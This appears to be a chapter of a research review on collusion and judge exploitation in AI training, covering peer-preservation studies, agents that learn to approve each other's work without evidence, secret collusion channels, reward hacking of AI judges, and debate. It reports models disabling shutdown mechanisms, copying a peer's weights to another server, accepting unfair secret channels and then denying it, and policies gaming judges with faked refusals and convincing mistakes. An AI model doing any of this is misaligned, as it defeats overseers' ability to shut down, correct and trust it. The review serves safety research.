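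The most striking rates are for actions other than grading. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials with a peer it had worked well with, and Gemini 3 Pro copied a peer's weights to another server in up to 97%. These figures show how far models may go to protect a peer, but they don't measure how often a judge would inflate a score. Models protected cooperative peers most strongly, but they also protected uncooperative ones.

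An independent replication with five of the models confirmed the general pattern. Rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within ten percentage points of the original rates, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than twenty. Extra reasoning made Gemini 3 Flash more protective and GPT-5.2 less so. Unlike the judge in the stakes experiment, Kimi K2.5 usually revealed what it was doing. In 99% of the trials where it misbehaved, it acknowledged the conflict with its instructions in its reasoning and gave a justification.

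The replication also replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. The four models protected the human about as often as they had protected the AI. The experiment had roughly 50 trials per condition, so it could have missed a difference of ten points, but it showed no sign that the models were especially loyal to other AIs.

Researchers disagree about the motive. The original study says the models may be playing a role, copying patterns from their training data, applying what they learned about avoiding harm too broadly, or genuinely trying to preserve their peers. Kahn also describes research at Google DeepMind which found that models' resistance to their own shutdown almost disappeared when the instructions did not stress the importance of achieving the assigned goal. Dawn Song, who led the peer-preservation study, replied that her team's instructions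 contained no such language.

Other details of the setting matter. In *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, Yang found that mentioning a peer raised GPT-4o's rate of self-protection from 1% to 43% and Gemini 3 Flash's from 2% to 83%. Some models in that experiment overrode the shutdown decision, some refused to take part and some complied fully.

A judge's motive for leniency affects what a developer should hide from it. If judges are reluctant to harm whoever they are grading, hiding the consequences of a low score should remove most of the leniency. If they favour partners that have cooperated with them, the developer also has to hide who wrote the work and how the two models have worked together before. Neither precaution is complete, because a policy can mention its own shutdown or a past favour in the text it submits for grading.

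## Mutual approval that grows over repeated interactions

Some models protect a peer they have worked well with even when nobody rewards them for it. Two models that work together repeatedly can also become lenient towards each other simply because leniency earns them points. In 2026, Xinrui Shi, Yanzhe Zhang and Diyi Yang built a game in which this happens. Luo and colleagues, who trained agents in the same game, report its main result, which is that in 93.6% of runs across ten models, the agents began to accept each other's work without the evidence the rules required.

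### A rule the agents cannot satisfy

Two agents play ten episodes and remember the earlier ones. In each episode, both complete a task, such as checking a program for bugs or searching a database, and the system logs every tool call they make. They then exchange messages, and each accepts or rejects the other's work. An agent may accept only if it has its partner's complete log, which is typically 3,000 to 17,000 characters long. The five rounds of messages can carry only about 1,000 characters, so an agent that follows this rule has to reject everything.

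The pair earns 10 points for each verdict that matches whether the work was correct. Both agents then learn which verdicts were right, and each writes a private note about the episode. Their instructions are to earn as many points as possible while following the rule.

Luo and colleagues ran the game with Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model that solved 87% of its tasks. No agent accepted work without the log in the first episode. By the third, more than half had done so at least once, and by the sixth, all had. In the last four episodes, both agents accepted 97.5% of the time.

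Agents seem to come to accept work without the log through their private notes. In the records of the original study, 98 of 100 Qwen3.6 agents wrote a note that relaxed the rule before they first accepted such work. Agents that were still rejecting it accepted it in the next episode 63.8% of the time after writing such a note, and 11.4% of the time otherwise. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 97.2% and 0%.

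Some agents instead agree openly to approve each other. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) quotes a Gemini agent proposing, "let's agree to accept if our conclusions seem reasonable". Of the 45 colluding pairs in that study, 9 started with such an agreement.

### Why approval pays better as the work improves

Luo and colleagues explain the drift with two short calculations. If an agent has no evidence and its partner's work is correct with probability p, accepting the work earns 10p points on average and rejecting it earns 10(1 − p). Accepting therefore earns more on average whenever p is above one half. At p = 0.87, accepting earns an average of 8.7 points and rejecting earns 1.3.

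The obvious repair is a penalty for approving bad work. Suppose accepting earns 1 point if the work is correct and costs 1 + λ points if it is not, while rejecting costs 1 point if the work is correct and earns 1 if it is not. Accepting then has the higher expected score when

p − (1 − p)(1 + λ) > (1 − p) − p,

which rearranges to

λ < (4p − 2) / (1 − p).

The extra penalty λ has to exceed this value before rejection pays.

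| Chance that the partner's work is correct | Penalty that λ must exceed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 70% | 2.7 |
| 87% | 11.4 |
| 95% | 36 |
| 99% | 196 |

The required penalty grows without limit as the partner improves. It also depends on a success rate that varies between tasks and changes during training, so a developer can't set it just once. With a very large penalty, a few rare failures would account for most of the variation in the reward, which makes training erratic.

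If this explanation is right, better models should collude more. The results for the ten original models loosely fit this prediction. On the ten task sequences that Luo and colleagues used for testing, the five models with the highest task success colluded in 77% of episodes on average, compared with 49% for the other five. But Gemini 3.7 Flash, one of the less accurate models, had the highest rate at 85%, and Gemma 4 31B colluded in only 14% of episodes despite solving 86% of its tasks.

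The same arithmetic applies to judges that gain weight from verified results. Suppose one judge approves every result without checking it, and another follows the developer's rule to reject any result submitted without evidence. The developer multiplies each judge's weight by exp(−loss), where the loss is 0 for a right verdict and 1 for a wrong one. If the first ten results all lack evidence but nine are correct, the careless judge ends up with about 3,000 (e⁸) times the weight of the judge that followed the rule. The developer has then almost entirely removed that judge's influence, even though no models colluded.

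A proper scoring rule helps with part of this problem. If the policy is right 87% of the time, a judge that hasn't checked an item can honestly report 87% instead of choosing between two verdicts. But the rule rewards checking only as much as it improves the judge's forecast. If the policy is right with probability p, a judge that always reports p has an expected squared error of p(1 − p), so even a perfect check can't reduce the error by more than that. This limit is 0.113 per item when the policy is right 87% of the time and 0.0099 when it is right 99% of the time. If checking takes effort, a judge in training may learn to stop checking as failures become rare.

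### What keeps it going

Cahyono asked what happens once the habit has formed. Pairs of agents played a shorter version of the game, limited to checking Python code, with two rounds of messages. After both agents had accepted in two episodes, Cahyono saved their history and restarted from it several times, changing one thing each time. The study used 15 histories from each of three models. The table shows how often both agents accepted in the next three to five episodes.

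| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops without notice | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops and the agents know | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Unexplained 10-point penalty | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Penalty with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops, past messages deleted | 0% | 100% | 45% |
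| Reward stops, one agent replaced | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reward stops, both memories wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Pairs that never received a reward did not collude in any of the 150 episodes per model, so the reward is needed to start collusion, but removing it doesn't end it. A Gemini agent that knew the reward had stopped still accepted, reasoning that "past experience shows strict adherence led to failure".

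The penalty made little difference on its own, although it should have removed the incentive. If the agent that accepts bears the 10-point penalty, its verdict on correct work earns nothing either way. On faulty work, accepting loses 10 points and rejecting gains 10, so rejecting never scores lower. But most of the work is correct, so the agents had little chance to notice the difference in four episodes. Naming the violation worked well for GPT-6-Luna and poorly for the other two.

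Without a reward, replacing one agent ended joint acceptance, but only because the newcomer followed the rule and never accepted work without a log. The remaining agent still accepted such work in 73% (GPT-6-Luna), 99% (DeepSeek) and 56% (Gemini) of its verdicts. When the reward continued, the newcomer learned to accept it too. The table shows the number of pairs in which both agents accepted such work in at least two of the five episodes after the change.

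| | One experienced agent, one newcomer | Two newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 15 of 30 | 2 of 15 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 13 of 15 | 4 of 15 |

Collusion returned in 69 of 90 pairs even when the newcomer came from another company. A developer who replaces a suspect judge but leaves its partner's memory intact may therefore see collusion again, and sooner than with two new models.

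Deleting only part of the memory did not reliably stop collusion. GPT-6-Luna's collusion depended on the record of past messages, while DeepSeek kept colluding whichever part Cahyono removed. Deleting the private notes had little effect on any of the three models, though these notes often precede the first unsupported acceptance. In a small trial with GPT-6-Luna, agents that could remember only their last five episodes stopped colluding as the rewarded episodes dropped out of memory.

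Repairing the channel worked best. Cahyono told the agents that they could now send complete logs, and planted faults in one agent's work. Agents with a history of collusion had not lost the ability or willingness to check. They accepted the faulty work in 0, 0 and 2 of 45 cases for the three models, almost the same as agents with no history, which never accepted it.

These rates probably overstate how persistent the habit is in general, because Cahyono kept only pairs that had colluded within ten episodes. Persistence also depends on the task. In a trial with five GPT-6-Luna pairs searching databases, collusion fell to 1 of 25 episodes once the agents knew that the reward had stopped. All the agents kept a full transcript of earlier episodes, and agents that store only summaries may behave differently.

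### Rewarding the evidence instead of the outcome

Luo and colleagues tried to train the habit out without changing the game. During training, the agents still saw the same points and the same feedback, but the training algorithm used a different reward for each verdict:

| | Verdict correct | Verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Complete log received | +1 | −1 |
| No complete log, agent rejects | 0 | 0 |
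| No complete log, agent accepts | −1 | −1 |

Without the log, rejecting always earns more than accepting, however good the partner is, so there is no penalty to tune. A correct verdict based on the log earns even more, so rejecting everything isn't the best strategy. An agent that rejects for lack of evidence is in effect abstaining, and loses nothing if the work later turns out to be correct. Developers who weight judges could do the same by not counting such rejections as errors.

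A program decides whether the log arrived by cutting it into 50-character pieces and checking that at least 99% of them appear word for word in the partner's messages. Because no AI judge makes this decision, the agents can't influence it through persuasion.

The method, called PROVE, also assigns credit separately to each step. A message earns the average reward of the two verdicts that follow it. A private note earns the reward of the agent's next verdict, which discourages notes that lead the agent to break the rule. The steps an agent takes to solve its own task earn 1 point if its answer is correct and lose 1 if it isn't. After four rounds of training, a version without this task reward had reduced task success from 85.8% to 80.8% and still colluded in 25.0% of episodes, while the full method had kept task success at 86.7% and reduced collusion to 8.3%.

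After the full twelve rounds, which used 192 six-episode games, both parties accepted in 1.0% of Qwen3.6-27B's episodes on new task sequences, down from 65.0%. Task success went from 87.0% to 86.5%, a change well within the margin of error. The drop in mutual acceptance lasted for all ten episodes and held when Luo and colleagues reworded the rule or changed the message limit.

The trained agents received more than three times as many notices that a rejection had been wrong, because they rejected more, but they were less likely to relax the rule in response. Before training, 78% of these notices led to a note relaxing the rule, and the agent acted on 72% of those notes. After training, the figures were 32% and 9%.

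The trained agents can follow the rule and still judge work badly. When the log cannot get through, they reject nearly all work, most of which is correct. Luo and colleagues report that the share of faulty work the agents rejected rose from 25.0% to 70.4%, but these figures combine games in which the log could get through with games in which it could not. The published rates are enough to calculate the share for each kind of game.

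| Faulty work accepted | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Log cannot get through | 21 of 26 | 1 of 26 |
| Log can get through | 18 of 26 | 15 of 28 |

Most of the improvement comes from refusing to accept anything without a log. When agents could send their logs, the trained ones still accepted about half of the faulty work. Some of those acceptances came without a complete log, but the reward itself may also be part of the reason. Once the log has arrived, an agent that accepts without reading it is right 87% of the time and earns 0.74 points on average, not far below the maximum of 1. The reward gives agents a strong reason to wait for evidence and a much weaker one to study it. (Cahyono's agents caught nearly all the faults in complete logs, but planted faults may be easier to spot than a model's own mistakes.)

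The method's largest limitation is that it needs evidence that a program can check and the agents can't tamper with. A developer could require that code pass its tests before a judge approves it, or that an analysis come with its original data. But if a judge has to decide whether an essay is persuasive, no document proves that it did so carefully. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't cover rules whose evidence takes judgement to assess. They also tested it in only one game, with one model and pairs of agents, so it is unclear whether an agent trained on one rule would respect another.

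### Offering models a private channel

In the log game, the reward pushes agents towards approval. Other experiments test whether models collude when given the opportunity. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) had teams of agents divide work among themselves, for example by choosing software tasks that suited their skills. All the agents could talk on a public channel. The researchers also gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel, without suggesting any use for it.

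An AI judge read the messages and rated them for collusion from 0 to 5. A separate measure, the coalition advantage, compared how far the two agents fell short of their best available choices with how far the rest of the team did. The advantage would rise if the pair used the channel to take the best tasks.

With the private channel, 11 of 19 models showed a higher coalition advantage than without it. Nakamura and colleagues call this unprompted collusion, but about half of the models would show an increase by chance if the channel had no effect. The average increase was 0.31 (95% confidence interval −0.52 to 1.19), so the true increase could easily be zero. The collusion rating did rise reliably, by an average of 0.51 points, though it rose by a full point or more in only two models.

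The agents' talk therefore changed more than their actions did. Some of that talk may have been harmless. In one of the paper's examples of unprompted collusion, an agent suggests that the pair avoid picking the same task, which would help the whole team. The clearest evidence of action comes from GPT-4.1 Mini, whose advantage rose by 2.18 in a longer test of 50 runs, but Nakamura and colleagues chose that model because it had already shown a large effect. When they instructed pairs to maximise their joint reward, 15 of 19 models gained an advantage. In a test with one instructed model, a monitor that posted suspicious private messages on the public channel removed most of the advantage.

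*Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) gave models an explicit choice about whether to collude in Liar's Bar, a card game in which players lay cards face down and may lie about them, and only the next player can challenge the claim. Before playing, a model could accept a secret channel to one other player, or secret hints for the two of them. Models were told that these tools were unfair to the other players, and the chosen partner also had to agree. Ten of twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time.

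Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were the two models that always refused. Both accepted the same tools when the offer described them neutrally, as private and exclusive but not unfair. The table shows how often these two and four newer models accepted the secret channel.

| Model | Described as unfair | Described neutrally |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 100% |
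| GPT-5.5 | 10% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 100% |

Accepting a neutral offer is less damning, because the offer includes no warning that private messages break the rules. But a developer who tests models only with openly unfair offers would learn little about how they respond to ordinary-looking ones. Asking the models afterwards may not reveal what they did, either. When an observer could see a model's own report but not the record of its choice, Claude Sonnet 5 always denied having accepted a tool. The two GPT models sometimes denied it, and Claude Opus 5 never did.

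Zeng and Rudzicz then let four small models play with the tools. With the secret channel, partners challenged other players' claims 30.7% of the time, down from 97.6%, and their average score rose from 10.3 to 31.8 points per game. Nearly three quarters of the private messages contained a promise not to challenge the partner. Of these experiments, this one is closest to a judge knowingly passing an ally's bad work. But the aim of the game was to win, and lying was part of it, so a model that colludes here might not collude as a judge.

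Because alliances required consent, models that refused could also block some of them. GPT-4.1 always accepted the secret channel, but it often chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner, and only 30% of its alliances went ahead.

### Whether "collusion" is the right word

The card players made promises to each other and took points from everyone else, but the agents in the log game mostly did neither. Their rule was impossible to satisfy, and the work they approved was usually correct. Cahyono calls the first acceptances a reasonable adaptation and sees only their persistence as the problem.

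The agents don't seem to trade favours either. An agent's best verdict is the same whatever its partner does. If agents were trading favours, they should have stopped approving partners that rejected their work. But when Luo and colleagues paired an untrained agent with a trained one that rarely accepted its work, the untrained agent still accepted without the log in 69.0% of its verdicts, compared with 72.5% when paired with another untrained agent. Cahyono's remaining agents also kept approving newcomers that rejected them.

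The agents also did not cover for each other in a further trial with GPT-6-Luna. An auditor asked each agent whether the complete log had arrived, and said that its partner would lose points if the answer was no. The agents had accepted 50 of 60 pieces of work in those episodes, but none of the agents lied to the auditor. When a partner admitted that its work might be wrong and asked for approval anyway, the agents accepted wrong work in only 2 of 27 cases.

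It is unclear whether this is collusion under either of two definitions. Zeng and Rudzicz use one that Foxabbott and others proposed in 2023, which requires that at least two agents gain and at least one other loses, regardless of intent. No other player loses points in the log game, so the definition fits only if the developer counts as the loser. If collusion instead means joint benefit at the expense of accuracy, the benefit is clear, but whether accuracy suffers depends on the comparison. Accepting everything is right 87% of the time and rejecting everything 13%, so the rule-breakers are the more accurate judges by a simple count.

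But under this rule, an acceptance should mean that someone has seen the evidence. Before training, Luo and colleagues' agents accepted 21 of 26 faulty pieces of work (81%) and 124 of 174 correct ones (71%) when the log could not get through, so their approval was no help in judging whether a particular piece was sound. Rejecting everything wouldn't separate good work from bad either, but it wouldn't imply that someone had checked the evidence. "Rubber-stamping" describes most of these pairs better than "collusion" does. A developer who looked only for secret agreements would miss most of these cases, because only a minority of the pairs ever made one.

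## Training on AI feedback when policy and judge adapt together

Agents that approve each other's work without checking it learn the habit through notes and memory. Training can produce a similar result by changing the models themselves, without either model intending it. If the judge overrates a certain kind of wrong answer, the policy learns to write more answers of that kind. If the developer also trains the judge on the policy's output without independent labels, the judge may increasingly approve whatever the policy now produces.

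How far this goes depends on how the developer trains the judge.

| What the developer does with the judge | Who gains when it approves a bad answer | What pushes back |
|---|---|---|
| Freezes it | The policy | Nothing |
| Retrains it on verified labels | The policy, until the judge's next update | The labels, for the kinds of answers they cover |
| Rewards it for agreement | The policy, and the judge if the others (or the policy) agree | Other judges, if most of them disagree |
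| Uses one model as policy and judge | The model as policy, and also as judge if its own verdicts become its labels | An outside check, if there is one |

### A judge that never changes

A frozen judge has nothing to gain, but the policy can still learn to exploit its mistakes. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small policies on grade-school maths problems in 12 pairings with different judges. The judges did not see the correct answers, and their confidence that an answer was right served as the reward. The table shows results for the smaller policy (0.5 billion parameters) over 150 training steps. The percentages refer to its answers to 200 problems that Wang kept out of training.

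| Judge | Answers the judge accepted | Answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

Average accuracy never rose by more than four points in any pairing. When Wang rewarded correct answers instead, the larger policy gained 5.4 points, but the smaller one showed no clear gain. So the judges may not be why the smaller policy failed to improve, but the weakest ones probably caused its steep declines.

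Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start were fooled less. But even the best judge, Qwen2.5 7B, accepted about half of the wrong answers by the end of training, up from about a fifth. In one answer it accepted, the policy correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

Liu and colleagues, whose policy learned to fake refusals, tested whether judges that reason before scoring are harder to exploit. They had a stronger model, gpt-oss-120b, score about 164,000 examples as the reference judge, then used those examples to train smaller judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. They trained three policies with these smaller judges, and the reference judge scored the policies' responses to 1,000 new prompts.

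Most policies trained with non-reasoning judges eventually received the top score of 9 from their own judge, while their scores from the reference judge fell. Larger judges delayed this but did not prevent it. The policies trained with the 4B and 8B reasoning judges also scored highly with the reference judge. But at least one of these policies, the small Llama model, got its high scores by faking refusals. The reference judge still failed to detect this after Liu and colleagues rewrote its instructions to target fake refusals.

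A judge's agreement with the reference judge on fixed examples did not predict how well it would work in training. A 14B non-reasoning judge, given scoring guidelines written by the reference judge, reached an agreement of 0.90 out of a perfect 1, but the reference judge gave poor scores to policies trained with it. The 4B reasoning judge reached only 0.86, yet policies trained with it scored highly with the reference judge.

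The reasoning judges' advantage seems to come from imitating the reference judge's reasoning, because reasoning judges trained without records of that reasoning also failed. The judges trained on those records may have learned the reference judge's blind spots along with its standards. If so, a developer who checks a policy with a judge closely related to the one that trained it could mistake exploitation of a shared weakness for real improvement.

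### Sharing one judge's reward among several policies

When several policies work as a team, the developer also has to decide how to divide the judge's reward. Park tested three ways in *Strong Sub-Agents in a Monitored "Private" Channel Under a Weak RL Supervisor*, a student project at Stanford. Teams of three Llama-3.1-8B agents discussed programming tasks in a supposedly private channel. A smaller frozen judge, Llama-3.2-3B, read the discussion and the program, but not its tests, and gave a score from 0 to 1.

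Under the shared rule, every agent received the full score. Under the individual rule, the judge graded each agent separately. Under the counterfactual rule, an agent received the difference between the team's score and the score after the system redid only that agent's contribution. The table gives averages over five training runs.

| How the reward was divided | Programs that passed their tests | Judge's average score | Excess of score over pass rate |
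|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 42% | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| Team, shared | 50% | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Team, individual | 48% | 0.73 | 0.25 |
| Team, counterfactual | 60% | 0.63 | 0.03 |

The counterfactual rule looks promising, but the evidence is weak because the experiment used only 50 held-out tasks and one pair of models. The difference in excess score between the shared and counterfactual rules is about two and a half standard errors, so it is probably not chance. But it is unclear why the rule would work, since an agent still gains by adding anything that raises the score the judge gives.

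The project also provides little evidence about collusion. Park tested for it with a text classifier that predicted from the discussion which programs the judge would overrate most. The classifier was right 74% of the time for a single agent, which has no one to collude with, and 67% to 73% of the time for teams. It was probably detecting the kind of writing that the judge overrates.

### A judge retrained on verified labels

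A frozen judge can't correct the mistakes that a policy has learned to exploit. *URPO (2025)* calls the problem "competence mismatch", because the policy keeps improving while the judge stays the same. Retraining the judge can fix this if the new labels don't depend on the judge's own verdicts.

Hong, Yan and colleagues (*Cooper*, 2025) took their labels from a program that compares maths answers with known solutions. The program rejects 37% of correct answers because of unusual formatting, but 96% of the answers it accepts are right. At each step, they took one of the policy's answers that the program had accepted and had another model make it wrong. They then trained the judge to score the original higher than the altered version.

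They compared this with a frozen judge and with using the program's verdict directly as the reward. The table shows average accuracy on five maths benchmarks.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.9% | 38.5% |
| Frozen judge | 38.9% | 24.8% |
| Program's verdict | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| Judge retrained during training | 58.0% | 42.7% |

The Qwen model's collapse under the frozen judge may be worse than the table shows, because the five scores published for it average only 29.2%. Retraining the judge prevented the collapse but scored only about half a point higher than using the program's verdict, so the judge adds little when a program can check every answer.

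The retrained judge's accuracy stayed near 89.7% on a fixed benchmark, but the policy's own accuracy is better evidence that retraining worked. The frozen judge had scored 89.4% on the same benchmark, and the policy still exploited that judge. A fixed benchmark doesn't contain the answers that a policy learns to write during training.

Other methods also suggest that the judge needs fresh examples. In *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric (2026)*, a model that writes grading criteria improved more when trained on the current policy's answers than on an earlier policy's. Training on the earlier policy's answers could even make the model worse. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric (2026)* likewise updates the criteria but leaves the judge frozen. *VeriFine (2026)* alternates between refining a judge and training a policy to reason about physical surroundings.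 The policy's reasoning score rose from 67.3 to 71.6 over three rounds, although this doesn't directly measure the judge's accuracy.

For tasks with no correct answer to compare against, *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) trains the judge on labels derived from how the answers were produced. A challenger model writes difficult tasks, and a solver model learns to answer them. The judge then learns to prefer the solver's answer to the challenger's, because only the solver has been trained to answer. It also learns to prefer an answer assembled from smaller subtasks to one the solver wrote in a single attempt.

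Some of these labels were wrong. When Claude Opus 4.8 compared the same answers, it agreed with the first kind of label 88% of the time at the start and about 66% later. For the second kind, agreement was only 21% in the first round, so most of that round's labels probably trained the judge to prefer the wrong answer. Agreement passed 50% in the fourth round and later reached 70% to 80%.

Even so, retraining the judge helped. The policy kept improving for ten rounds, whereas with a frozen judge it levelled off after about three. With the retrained judge, the policy scored 1.7 points higher on tasks with checkable results and 4.4 points higher on open-ended ones. The 1.7-point gain is stronger evidence, because AI judges also scored the open-ended tasks and may favour the same answers as the training judge. The judge also improved on RM-Bench, a separate test of judges.

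### A judge rewarded for agreement

Agreement is easier to measure than correctness. The simplest way to reward agreement uses no separate judge. The policy answers a question several times, and each answer earns a reward if it matches the most common one. Suppose a policy gives one particular wrong answer half the time and the right answer a third of the time. The wrong answer will usually be the most common, so training makes the policy give it more often, which makes it even more likely to be rewarded. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth (2025)* proves that training on this reward eventually makes the policy always give the answer that was most likely at the start, whether or not it is right.

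The policy can also find a single answer that earns the reward on every question. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision? (2026)* describes a small model that learned to answer "0" to science problems after this kind of training. In two examples, it worked out the correct result in its reasoning, then gave "0" as its final answer and received the full reward because all its attempts agreed.

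The collapse may take time to appear. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train? (2025)*, training with majority voting improved results without access to correct answers, but with longer training the reward rose suddenly while accuracy on new problems collapsed. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients (2026)* notes that researchers still disagree about when this kind of training works.

A separate judge can drift in a similar way if it learns from the policy's output. *A Tiny, Exact Lab for Judge-Policy Self-Play* (Sarr, 2026) presents a toy model of this. The policy writes strings of four symbols from an alphabet of eight, so there are only 4,096 possible outputs. Each has a fixed true quality that is hidden from the judge. With so few outputs, Sarr could calculate the policy's average quality and the judge's accuracy exactly.

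When both models kept learning, the policy improved in the first round and then almost stopped improving. By the third round, it was writing nearly the same string every time. The judge's scores for the policy's output kept rising, while the judge's accuracy across all possible strings fell. The table shows the final results for each version.

| How the judge was updated | Policy's true quality | Judge's rank correlation with true quality |
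|---|---|---|
| At the normal pace | 1.59 | 0.45 |
| Never | 1.61 | 0.72 |
| At the normal pace, averaging several judges | 1.75 | 0.48 |
| Once for every ten policy updates | 1.91 | 0.67 |
| Once for every ten, with a few true labels | 1.98 | 0.72 |
| With constant correction towards true quality | 2.21 | 0.99 |

Updating the judge more slowly helped more than averaging several judges, and adding a few true labels helped a little more. Freezing the judge kept it accurate but barely improved the policy, so the judge's drift can't be the only problem.

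This toy model can show that such a loop is possible, but not how strong it would be in language models, because its networks are tiny and process no language. Sarr also reported the best setting found for each remedy, and one unusually bad run lowered the average for updates at the normal pace. Averaging judges removed that run without improving the best runs, which suggests that about half the apparent benefit of slower updates could come from avoiding that run.

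### One model in both roles

Using one model as both policy and judge removes the need for a separate judge. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) tested this setup without showing the model the correct answers. Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each grade-school maths question and judged them itself. Training then made the answers it had accepted more likely than those it had rejected. Zhou used the correct answers only to audit the results.

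After two rounds, the model accepted 94% of its answers to 1,319 test questions, up from 72%, but its accuracy fell from 21% to 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose by about three points and the judge's overestimate stayed the same. Rewarding the judge's approval therefore seems to have increased the overestimate.

This could happen without the judge becoming more lenient. Zhou had the original, untrained judge grade wrong answers from before and after training. It accepted 65% of the earlier ones and 89% of the later ones, so the policy had learned to make more convincing mistakes. Judges from other companies also accepted more of the later wrong answers. Gemma-3-12B's acceptance rate rose from 76% to 92%.

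Training against several judges did not solve the problem. When an answer earned a reward only if three judges from different model families all approved it, the share of wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73%. The policy had learned to make mistakes that judges in general overlook, since a fourth judge that took no part in training accepted 85% of the wrong answers, up from 56%.

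A judge can overstate a policy's accuracy by at most the share of answers that are wrong. That share was 79% here, and the judge overstated accuracy by 74 percentage points. Zhou had deliberately kept accuracy low by restricting the model's reasoning. In a test where the model could reason freely and was right 84% of the time, the overstatement was under 9 points. With Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, the inflation appeared in only three of five training runs.

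A simple change to the judging procedure worked much better than adding judges. When the judge had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's, it accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 72% when it was only told to recompute the result. In a related version, the judge solved the problem without seeing the policy's answer. When this method was used as the training reward, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. This method needs a judge that can solve the problem and an answer that can be matched exactly, so it doesn't extend easily to essays.

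Other methods use outside information about correct answers to train the combined model. *SPARK (2025)* trains one model to solve reasoning problems and judge solutions, using a rule that checks the final answers. *Sci-CoE (2026)* starts with a small set of labelled scientific problems, then lets the model's solutions and checks reinforce each other without correct answers. That second stage carries the risk, described in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models (2026)*, that a policy and judge may settle on the same shortcuts if nothing outside the loop corrects them.

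An outside anchor doesn't guarantee improvement either. In *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation*, Batjargal and Tomuro (2026) adapted SPARK to programming, with unit tests as the anchor. They trained one version of a 3B model only to write programs and another also to compare and repair them. At the same stage of training, the second version's output probabilities had drifted about 34 times as far from the original model's as the first version's had, by a standard measure. The second version solved 77.1% of new problems on the first attempt, while the first version and the original model each solved 79.6%.

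That gap is only about four problems out of 164, from a single training run. The result also provides little evidence about collusion, because unit tests set the policy's reward and repairing programs had twenty times the weight of comparing them. But it suggests that training the same parameters for both roles can make a model worse at one of them, even when the labels are sound.

### When training also changes judge weights

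In a weighted panel, mistakes by the judge with the most weight can raise the policy's reward the most. Training will therefore tend to find that judge's weaknesses first, so a judge that gained its weight through honest grading may become less reliable because of that weight.

Verified results can correct this only if they come from the policy's current answers. The frozen judge that Hong and colleagues used would have kept a high weight while the policy was exploiting it if that weight had been based on benchmark accuracy. The developer should also set each judge's weight using examples that weren't used to retrain it, since a judge may do better on examples it has learned from.

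If weights depend on agreement, training can remove the disagreement that would reveal a problem. In the earlier example, three of five judges overlook a bug, and agreement-based weights favour those three. If the developer also trains every judge towards the panel's verdict, the other two will learn to overlook the bug as well. All five then agree, their weights even out, and the panel looks more reliable than before. Discarding answers on which judges disagree has a similar effect. *Judging the Judges (2026)*, which uses such a filter, warns that it may remove cases where one judge correctly noticed a safety problem that the others missed.

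Ordinary training compares answers scored with the same judge weights, so it does not directly reward a policy for increasing the future weight of a judge that scores it highly. But weight can still shift towards judges that give high scores to what the policy already writes, and the policy will then write more of it. This could happen in Sparta Alignment, because its weighted verdicts both train the models that serve as judges and change their weights.

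Few studies test this combination directly. Wang, Liu and colleagues and Zhou kept each judge's influence fixed during training, and Sarr gave every judge in the toy panel equal weight. A more direct test would train the same policy against two panels that differ only in whether the judges' weights are fixed or changing, then use hidden correct answers to compare how many bad answers each panel approved.

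## Debate: whether rivalry between models prevents collusion

In debate, two models argue in front of a judge and only one can win. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way to train models on questions too hard for the judge to answer alone. Both debaters state an answer, then take turns making short statements, and the judge picks a winner. If the question is where to go on holiday, one debater might say Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge can now decide by checking one fact about passports. The method relies on the hypothesis that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

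### Why a truce doesn't pay

Suppose the judge gives the first debater a score r between 0 and 1, and the second receives 1 − r. The second debater notices an error in the first one's answer, and pointing it out would lower r from 0.6 to 0.1. If the second debater stays silent, it scores 0.4 instead of 0.9, and the first scores 0.6 instead of 0.1. The two scores always add up to 1, so no deal between the debaters can leave both better off.

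The argument that rivalry prevents collusion fails if the debaters' total reward can change. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, warn that debaters may then settle on "I won't tell on you if you don't tell on me", for example if the developer rewards both whenever both answers look good. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters for honesty and saw the same problem. The developer has no independent definition of honesty, so the debaters could earn the reward by telling consistent lies.

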